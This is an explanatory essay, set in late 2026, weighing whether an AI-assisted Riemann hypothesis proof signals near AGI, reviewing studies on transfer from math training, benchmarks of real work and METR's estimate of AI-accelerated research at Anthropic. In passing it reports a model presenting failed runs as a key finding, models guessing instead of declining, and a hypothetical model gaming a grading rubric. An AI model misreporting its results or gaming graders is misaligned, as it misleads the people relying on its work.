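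The proof should also have changed AGI forecasts less than it would have in 2024, because by October 2026 AI had solved a weak form of the problem and was already clearly better at mathematics than at many other tasks. Most forecasters were still very surprised by the proof.

### How far the method might reach

Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile is not immediately deadly, but most of the work of enrichment is already done at 15%, and the same equipment can do the rest. The comparison is apt if more of the training that made AI good at mathematics would also make it good at AI research. Yudkowsky thinks it would, because both fields consist of things one can test. If AI research depends largely on other skills, more of the same training might only make AI better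 at mathematics.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. He says the same of software engineering and cybersecurity, the two other fields in which AI advanced most over the previous year. He therefore thinks AI may within months be good enough at AI research to begin a self-reinforcing cycle of improvement.

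Progress in three fields is better evidence than progress in one, but all three may have advanced because their results are easy to check. A program can run code to see whether it works, and an attack on a computer system either succeeds or fails. If so, Häggström's argument applies to the parts of AI research that have quick tests, such as making a training program run faster, but less to choosing which expensive experiments to run. Measurements of how much AI is already speeding up AI research are more direct evidence on this question than any theorem.

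One objection to these conclusions is that the problem was easier than people had thought. Häggström regards this as mostly "cope" and quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who has long argued alongside Yudkowsky that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Soares accepts the point but adds that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might be "easier than expected" too.

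The reply is a good answer to anyone who is reassured by the problem's easiness. People who misjudged the difficulty of one famous problem should be less sure of their other judgements. The 76,000-line version supports the premise that the problem was easier than people thought, at least a little, because it shows that the proof needed far less than the first release suggested. The unfinished 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, who worked without AI, will add more support if it turns out to be repairable. However, Soares's conclusion requires people to have overestimated the difficulty of AI algorithms too. Mathematicians may have overestimated the difficulty of the hypothesis for reasons specific to it, for example because nobody who knew Stepanov's method well also knew enough about theta lifts. A model trained on both literatures would have an advantage there, but a much smaller one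 where the obstacle is a lack of experimental data.

Snider accepts that the proof means short timelines, but not that it makes a catastrophe more likely. He thinks it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act broadly and independently in the world, since it might now help with AI safety research. He also credits Claude with working on the problem for weeks without cheating or steering Alpöge towards an easier one. One well-behaved project is weak evidence of trustworthiness. The order Snider describes also matters for AGI, because the companies were training their models for independent work in the world all along. That ability still lagged behind mathematics, so progress in one evidently does not bring equal progress in the other.

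Williams has this kind of gap in mind when he suggests that the skill may not extend beyond abstract domains. Success at mathematics, including this proof, fits his suggestion and Yudkowsky's view equally well, so only results from work unlike mathematics can decide between them.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

Kevin Buzzard said after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this makes the achievement hollow. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, letting readers see for themselves that a theorem is true. Ordinary proofs do this even though they often contain gaps and small mistakes. A formal proof of 17 million lines has no gaps, but a human reader can only trust the programs that checked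 it.

The mathematician Brian Conrad went further and told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. In the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that is no longer true. Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who takes the right book off the shelf in an infinite library, then conceded that this gave him too little credit. Either way, people can now start reading the proof. That summer, Tao had urged mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on finding a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

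De Toffoli and Duede are persuasive about what mathematicians want from a proof. Their argument also bears on AGI, because explaining proofs to colleagues is a large part of a mathematician's job and is hard to mark automatically. If models stayed bad at explanation while their proofs kept improving, that would suggest that training had made them good mainly at what a checker rewards.

So far the evidence is mixed. The 60,000-page prose version was unreadable, and according to Alpöge, its first theorem began with an explanation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Within two days, though, Rubinstein had used Claude and AI tools from two other companies to draft a guide to the proof for readers trained in classical number theory. The guide, now 265 pages long, works through the simplest case in full, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen statements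 it does not prove.

### The comparison with Deep Blue

Marcus wrote that the proof felt like Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force" by special-purpose methods that did not generalize to much else. Some parts of this comparison are better supported than others.

Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine whose chips could only generate chess moves. Claude is a general language model, so Marcus applies the description to its tools, Lean and the library Mathlib. Hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, spent years writing Mathlib's two million lines. Medicine and business have nothing like it, which is a reason to expect slower progress in those fields. But using specialized tools doesn't make the model itself special-purpose, and AI has also found many research results without writing any Lean. Still, outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic trained this unreleased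 version so heavily on mathematics that it became worse at other things.

**Brute force.** Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second and discarded nearly all of them. Marcus's evidence that the Riemann proof also used brute force is its length, which he gave as 250,000 pages. That number was a joke, and a proof's length doesn't show how much searching went into finding it. Alpöge said that he had let the text grow because he couldn't make it readable, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Three days after Marcus's article, the short version confirmed that much of the text was unnecessary. Claude may still have tried a vast number of dead ends, but nothing in the finished proof implies that it did.

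As of 22 November, Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. But the chain of theta lifts is at least a new connection between known areas, which is one of the two things Tao had expected a proof to need. That makes AlphaGo a closer parallel than Deep Blue. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. The parallel doesn't favour either side of the AGI debate, though, because AlphaGo was as narrow as Deep Blue. Mathematicians won't know whether the chain is useful for other problems until they understand it.

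The comparison with Deep Blue fails most clearly on what else each system can do. Within a week of the announcement, people had used Claude to run the checks on the proof, draft a guide to it and write a much shorter version. Deep Blue could not even discuss its own games. However, these tasks are all close to mathematics or programming, so they don't resolve Williams's doubt. Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn, who gives negotiating a better contract and correctly working out a company's taxes as examples of work that the proof doesn't help with. Anyone can give both jobs to a released Claude model and have a lawyer and an accountant mark the results, which was never possible with Deep Blue.

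## Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

A model that can prove theorems and prepare a tax return may have learned the two skills separately, because companies train their models on many kinds of work. To find out whether training on mathematics improves other abilities, researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics alone and compare it with the original.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

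Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions word by word. A larger Qwen model wrote these solutions, with long reasoning for one copy and without it for the other. Huan and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

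They tested every copy on four mathematics benchmarks and eight others. Four of the eight required reasoning about programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical exam questions. The other four, which they called non-reasoning tasks, covered answering questions about a passage (CoQA), following instructions (IFEval), recognising invented facts (HaluEval) and common sense about time (MC-TACO).

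Their Transferability Index compares improvement outside mathematics with improvement in mathematics:

*relative gain on a benchmark = (score after training − score before) / score before*

*index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics*

For example, reinforcement learning raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 13.0% to 55.7%, a relative gain of 42.7 / 13.0 = 3.28. The gains on the other three mathematics benchmarks were 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, so the average across all four is 1.759. The gains on the four non-reasoning benchmarks were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, an average of 0.516. The index for non-reasoning tasks is therefore 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 = 29.3.

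The copies that imitated solutions got worse at these tasks. Their indices were −41.2 with long reasoning and −250.2 without it, and the long-reasoning copy's score on HaluEval fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 public models and saw much the same pattern. In their detailed comparison, all nine fine-tuned models had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one, with DAPO-Qwen-32B the exception at −6.8.

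The sign of the index is more reliable than its size. Most of the 29.3 comes from CoQA, where the original model scored only 10%, so a rise of 18 points counted as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be less than 5. The planning benchmark has a similar effect on the index for other reasoning tasks. The original model scored 10.7% on its multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing, so some of the later improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. The index can also become very large when a model hardly improves at mathematics. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, mainly because its average gain in mathematics was only 0.18.

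### Why imitation did more damage

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because it changes the model less. The model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly strengthens some of its existing habits. Imitation also teaches it another model's wording, including words unrelated to solving the problem.

They found signs of this in what the models wrote. When they asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning produced only 14 tokens (words or parts of words) that the original model would have ranked differently. A fine-tuned copy produced 158, including "Wait" many times, because fine-tuning had trained it to reason at length even when the task didn't need it.

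This explains why reinforcement learning did less harm, but not why it improved anything outside mathematics. The explanation doesn't fit the measurements perfectly either. Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original's. On non-reasoning tasks, the shift was 36.9 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 38.2 for the one that imitated long reasoning. Despite these nearly equal shifts, the first copy improved and the second got much worse.

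### Five ways to train on mathematics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five kinds of training, using public models and some they trained themselves. They compared each model with a similar one that had not had the mathematical training. These were the results on general reasoning tests, such as logic puzzles, science questions and programming:

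| Training | Model | Results on general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More reading of mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | Better on 6 of 8 tests |
| Imitating answers to 10 million science and mathematics questions | MAmmoTH2 | Better on 4 of 8, worse on 3 |
| Imitating short mathematics solutions | Two models based on Mistral-7B | Each worse on 6 of 8 |
| Imitating long mathematics solutions that include self-checking | LIMO | Better on 6 of 6 |
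| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B-SimpleRL | Better on 3 of 4, unchanged on 1 |

LIMO was trained on only 817 examples, far too few to teach it much mathematics. But after this training it wrote much longer answers, including to questions outside mathematics. On LogiQA, a logic test, its average answer grew from 414 tokens to 2,303, and its score rose from 65.4% to 73.1%.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the length of the solutions was the reason. They trained a new version of s1.1, another model that had learned from long solutions, using the same questions but shortened solutions. The original s1.1 had beaten its starting model on five of the six general tests, but the new version did worse than the starting model on five. Since the questions were the same, the benefit seems to have come more from learning to work at length and check results than from mathematical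 knowledge.

The two studies may seem to disagree about imitation because they mostly tested different things. Both included LIMO, but Zhou and colleagues tested only reasoning, while Huan and colleagues gave it an index of +16.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 for non-reasoning tasks. Both studies found that reinforcement learning on mathematics usually helps with other reasoning, and that imitating long solutions can help too. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation tends to damage abilities that don't need long reasoning.

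### A re-run in 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the reinforcement learning with Huan and colleagues' data. They used the same Qwen model and also Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model. The table gives the scores before and after training in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen, 2025 | Qwen, 2026 | Gemma, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
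| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
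| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Qwen also improved at programming, science and planning, though by less. It got worse at following instructions and recognising invented facts, both of which had improved in the earlier result. Gemma, trained on the same problems, got worse at science and planning. The claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalizes well is therefore too strong. Such training often helps with similar tasks, but its effect on other tasks depends on the model and the details of the training.

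Cheng and colleagues propose that the results are mixed because training changes which methods a model prefers. Suppose a model has three methods for a new task and chooses A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. If training on mathematics rewards A and B equally but never C, then in an idealised version of their theory the model stops using C and still chooses A three times as often as B, so it now chooses A 75% of the time. Its chance of choosing the right method rises from 30% to 75% if only A works on the new task, but falls from 60% to zero if only C works.

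The Qwen model's answers partly fit this account. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to that question. Training can also make a model succeed at problems it almost never solved before. On BoxNet, a reasoning task, mathematics training raised the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

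*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models trained on artificial tasks and tested on mathematics. Their preference for certain strategies transferred, but they still needed practice in mathematics to carry out the steps well.

### Mathematics improves easily

Training a model on other subjects can improve its mathematics surprisingly well. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that after training on logic puzzles alone, a 7-billion-weight model solved 36% of a set of very hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training a small Qwen model on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles.

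Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found that a model improved almost as much at mathematics when it was trained without exact marks. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with exact marks and another on ordinary chat requests. A separate model, trained on human preferences, graded the chat answers without seeing a reference answer. Training on mathematics raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.8%, and training on chat raised it to 79.2%. Both copies also gained about 24 points on a programming test, although the mathematics problems included almost no programming.

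If nearly any training improves a small model's mathematics, an improvement in mathematics is little evidence of what else the model has learned. For the same reason, experiments on transfer need a comparison copy of the model trained on something other than mathematics, or a researcher could mistake the general effect of reinforcement learning for an effect of training on mathematics. Neither of the 2025 studies included such a copy in its reinforcement learning experiments.

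### From small models to the largest

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and most are from the Qwen family. The largest commercial models differ from these in ways that could make transfer look weaker or stronger.

Much of the improvement in a small model may come from bringing out abilities it already has. Yin and colleagues got most of the gain in mathematics and programming from 1,000 chat requests, which is too little to teach a model either subject. A leading model already answers in the right form and works through problems at length, so it has less to gain this way. The large jumps on CoQA and ACPBench are therefore weak evidence of what more training on mathematics would do for Claude or GPT-6.

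The losses from training on mathematics alone are also a poor guide to whether a general model must become narrow, because a company can train the model on conversation and office work as well. When Yin and colleagues replaced half the mathematics problems with chat requests and used the preference model to grade the answers to both, the score for open-ended conversation rose by almost 20 points and the mathematics score stayed about the same.

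Size alone doesn't seem to determine how much transfers. Huan and colleagues compared three models trained with similar reinforcement learning. Their transfer indices for non-reasoning tasks were 104.5 for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 11.4 for the one with 7 billion and 76.6 for the one with 14 billion. Cheng and colleagues used curves to predict the effect of longer training, which worked well for mathematics at nearly twice the computing power but was less reliable for programming and planning. Extrapolating from these experiments to a model with thousands of times more training is even riskier.

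In large models too, a higher mathematics score probably doesn't guarantee improvement elsewhere. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found only limited gains outside mathematics, even where reinforcement learning preserved other skills. But these experiments can't rule out that a model learns something more general from months of work on research problems than from thousands of school exercises.

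### The argument from checkable answers

If transfer is limited, a model mostly gets better at the kinds of work it can practise. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a post quoted by Willison (2025). He wrote that a model can practise something only if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for the good ones.

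Mathematics meets all three conditions, but a model negotiating a contract can't repeat the negotiation a thousand times with the same people, and it may take years to find out whether the contract was good. By this argument, AI has progressed less in most other work than its gains in mathematics suggest, and the Riemann proof would be almost as likely if AGI were far away as if it were near.

Yin and colleagues' experiment supports an important part of this argument, because more practice on checkable questions did not make up for a lack of practice on open-ended ones. They measured open-ended conversation by how often a language model acting as judge rated a model's answer above a reference answer. Training on mathematics problems whose answers can be marked exactly raised this figure from 4.3% to 29.9%. A public model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers, from many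 subjects, reached only 30.3%.

### Training without exact marks

The same experiment also provides the best evidence against the argument. The copy trained on chat requests reached 61.2%, although its grader could not check whether its answers were right. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with a model twice the size and with smaller graders. So developers can train models on work that no program can mark exactly, as long as another model can judge it reasonably well.

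The size of the real improvement is less clear, because the grader and the judge were both language models and may have favored the same kinds of answers. With a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the copy trained on chat requests still won, but by 21.9% to 8.9%. The test also consisted of single answers to single requests, and writing one answer that a judge prefers is much easier than managing a project for a month.

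Olympiad proofs in ordinary language are even harder to mark exactly, but language models already grade them, as in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5. People agree far less, however, about what makes a good business strategy than about what makes a valid proof.

Where standards are less clear, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to grade an answer. The criteria for a wedding plan might be that it stays within the budget, that the room holds all the guests and that there is a vegetarian meal. *RUBAS* (2026) describes studies that used rubrics to train models in medical and scientific reasoning, instruction following and multi-step conversations. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that using exact marks for some problems and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

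Rubrics make parts of a vague task checkable, but someone has to know which parts matter. A plan could meet every criterion above and still seat two feuding relatives at the same table. Training against the list doesn't reward a model for handling anything the list omits. Experts can add criteria, but only field by field, which is slower than generating more mathematics problems.

Another reply is that checkable work may be valuable enough by itself. Programming is a large and well-paid occupation, programs can test much of its output, and software can automate many other jobs. Training on mathematics sometimes helps with programming. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on a programming test from 79.8% to 91.4%. Programming is also a large part of AI research, so this reply is strongest as an argument that AI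 could speed up its own development.

Progress in programming is weaker evidence that AI can already do most cognitive work. Tests can show that a program returns the right numbers, but not that the customer asked for the right program or that colleagues will be able to maintain it. Even if AI could do everything in programming that a test can check, it could not use tests to practise plenty of the work that teachers, managers and lawyers do.

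### An experiment that could decide

A company with a leading model could test these arguments much more directly by giving three copies of the model the same amount of extra training. The first would train on mathematics with exact marks, the second on legal work graded with rubrics, and the third, for comparison, on ordinary chat requests. Lawyers, accountants and managers would then grade all three on long, realistic tasks without knowing which copy had done the work.

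If the mathematics copy became clearly better than the chat copy at contracts and accounts, and improved further with more mathematics training, that would seriously weaken the argument from checkable answers, and mathematical milestones would be good evidence of wider progress. If only the legal copy improved, and only at legal work, AGI might still be near, but its arrival would depend on how quickly developers could build good graders for each field, and a famous proof would be weak evidence that they could do so quickly.

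The replies would be weakened most if the legal copy's rubric scores kept rising while the lawyers saw no improvement in its work. That would mean the model had learned to score well on the rubric without doing better legal work, and that developers had not yet found a substitute for the exact grading possible in mathematics.

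## How the strongest mathematical models do at other work

The commercial models that lead in mathematics mostly lead on other benchmarks too, but the order often changes on tests built from real jobs. Because these scores come from finished models, they can't show which training produced which skill.

### One factor behind many scores

Suppose researchers give 50 models the same two tests and plot each model as a point, with one score on each axis. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, the points form a long, narrow cloud. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest and calculates how much of the total variation lies along it. With 40 tests the cloud has 40 dimensions, but the procedure is the same. If every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, and all the tests have the same spread, the longest direction accounts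 for this share of the variation:

*(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k*

For 40 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 51%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 2.5%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores. FrontierMath, programming tests and graduate-level science questions all had positive weights in it, so a model that was above average at mathematics was usually above average at the others. A separate Epoch AI analysis of model rankings found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so models' ranks in one category typically account for a little under half of the variation in their ranks in another.

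Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling. Epoch AI points out that comparing models of different ages raises the correlation between FrontierMath and other tests on which current models differ.

The result also depends on which tests go into the analysis. The *ADELE technical blog* describes two studies from 2023, one of which found three separate abilities in language models while the other found only one. Most benchmarks cover work that is easy to grade, so a factor calculated from them doesn't measure how models do at other work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not their number. A group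 of machines could therefore have a very strong common factor even if they all lacked the same human skills.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same pattern. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. In the deep world, a mathematical milestone would be strong evidence of wider progress, but in the contingent world it would mainly show that a company had invested in mathematics.

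A second, much weaker component separated agent tasks, such as operating a computer, from vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Claude models were at the agent end and GPT-5 was at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, though the component was only borderline significant.

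Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the pattern persisted in most generations of Claude up to May 2026, although the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for the two newest models. Six months later, an unreleased Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's improvement in mathematics could have come from gains in general ability or from Anthropic starting to train it harder on the subject, and the scores are consistent with both.

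### How long a task models can finish

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how far apart two abilities are, because 60% on one test may be harder to reach than 90% on another. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, instead uses a common unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across several fields. On contest mathematics, science questions and programming, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer by looking at its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A model that could do an hour of contest mathematics could thus do only about a minute of this computer work.

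That gap has since narrowed considerably. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, which is the model's own working time and not a time horizon. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures at once: its general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have caused the acceleration.

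The comparison supports a moderate view of how uneven AI abilities are. Mathematics was far ahead of computer use in 2025, but computer use was improving too. If the weaker skills keep improving at the same rate, a 64-fold gap amounts to only six doublings, or two and a half years at five months per doubling. This calculation works only for skills that someone has found a way to test and train. Even among those, METR warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

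### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' jobs. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his work to models, and they failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test with five categories of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff grade the results against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

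In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place in office work, with an average of 65%. But Astra was well ahead in mathematics, and Epoch was 99% sure that it was the more capable model overall, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two models were roughly level on Epoch's general index. A difference that large suggests that the index doesn't measure something employers would care about. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

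Most of the failures were errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

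That last weakness may explain much of the contrast with mathematics. Lean returns an error message when a model writes a bad proof, so the model can try again. Extra attempts don't help a model fix a cluttered chart if it can't distinguish that chart from a clean one.

A model that averages 65% may automate less than 65% of a job, since the items it misses may be the hard ones and somebody still has to find and fix every mistake. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently (real mistakes tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration). At 65% per item, it gets everything right about 1% of the time. That rises to 14% of the time at 82% per item, and 60% of the time at 95%. A model can therefore improve for years without being able to take over a task, and then take it over quite suddenly.

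Hong and colleagues have already dropped one task, simple chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered also lowers the average. The test covers only one research institute, which has its own house style, and the people who set the standard also do the grading. But it tests what matters for most definitions of AGI, and it does so with the same models that were close to full marks on FrontierMath.

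### Professional and freelance projects

Results from other tests of paid work vary widely, largely because some testers do more of the work in advance than others. OpenAI's GDPval gives models carefully prepared tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, while AI's economic effects remained muted. The Remote Labor Index instead uses 240 complete freelance projects from 23 fields, with the original files. According to Epoch AI's review of such benchmarks, human raters compare the model's work with the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures were below professional standard, and about a third were incomplete or in unusable form.

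The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and provides little evidence about current models. It is still useful to compare with GDPval, because models from about the same period did so much better on GDPval. Someone had already turned the GDPval jobs into clear, self-contained assignments, as a mathematician does with a problem when stating a conjecture.

A more recent and longer test from Artificial Analysis (2026) simulates several weeks of office work with thousands of source files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor, enough to win about 63% of comparisons between the two, but it presented its work less well. Strength in mathematics evidently does not make a model good at declining questions it cannot answer. In the firm's test of factual knowledge, Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, down from 92% for the previous model. Its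 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed on 59% in November, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% in late October.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering. Its results against Fable 5.2 at Epoch were almost the reverse. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking the models' commercial importance, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that AI can do *most* cognitive work.

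The writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The phrase describes the test results well, but the model's performance is too uneven to count as AGI by the everyday definition.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. He argued against measuring skill itself because a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task. By his standard, a person who learns a game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that beats them after ten million practice games.

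ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure this with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. According to a statement by ARC Prize that OpenAI published with the model, GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this a step change in solving unfamiliar tasks and in learning how to solve them.

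Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. MindStudio explains that OpenAI's version preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The model could work out the rules of a new game very well, but its score depended heavily on software that saved its reasoning. That is a fair way to run a shipped product. It is less like how a person learns a job over several months, because saving the reasoning from one game doesn't change what the model knows in the next.

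This result is better evidence about AGI than most mathematical milestones, because it concerns learning and the particular games were new. It is still unclear whether companies had trained on many similar games, which would be an indirect form of Chollet's "buying". The games also have fixed rules and a clear way to win. Other tests of learning have been less favourable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) presented a test based on the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, which suggested that models struggle to learn from experience, though the test predates Astra's release.

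### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Mathematical models' weakness at other work would matter less if they could speed up the research needed to fix it. Olle Häggström expects them to, and the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic.

METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this. They compare growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 with growth before then:

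| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

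METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR calls this estimate very uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon.

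Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published numbers cover benchmark scores, many of them close to the maximum, and METR is unsure how they relate to real-world usefulness. "Twice as fast" doesn't necessarily mean twice as much progress on the kind of judgement that Epoch AI's tasks require.

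In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. The rise is striking even if the ratings are generous, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the old time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times (1 / 0.74). To double the pace, AI would also have to save people a lot of time on the work they still lead.

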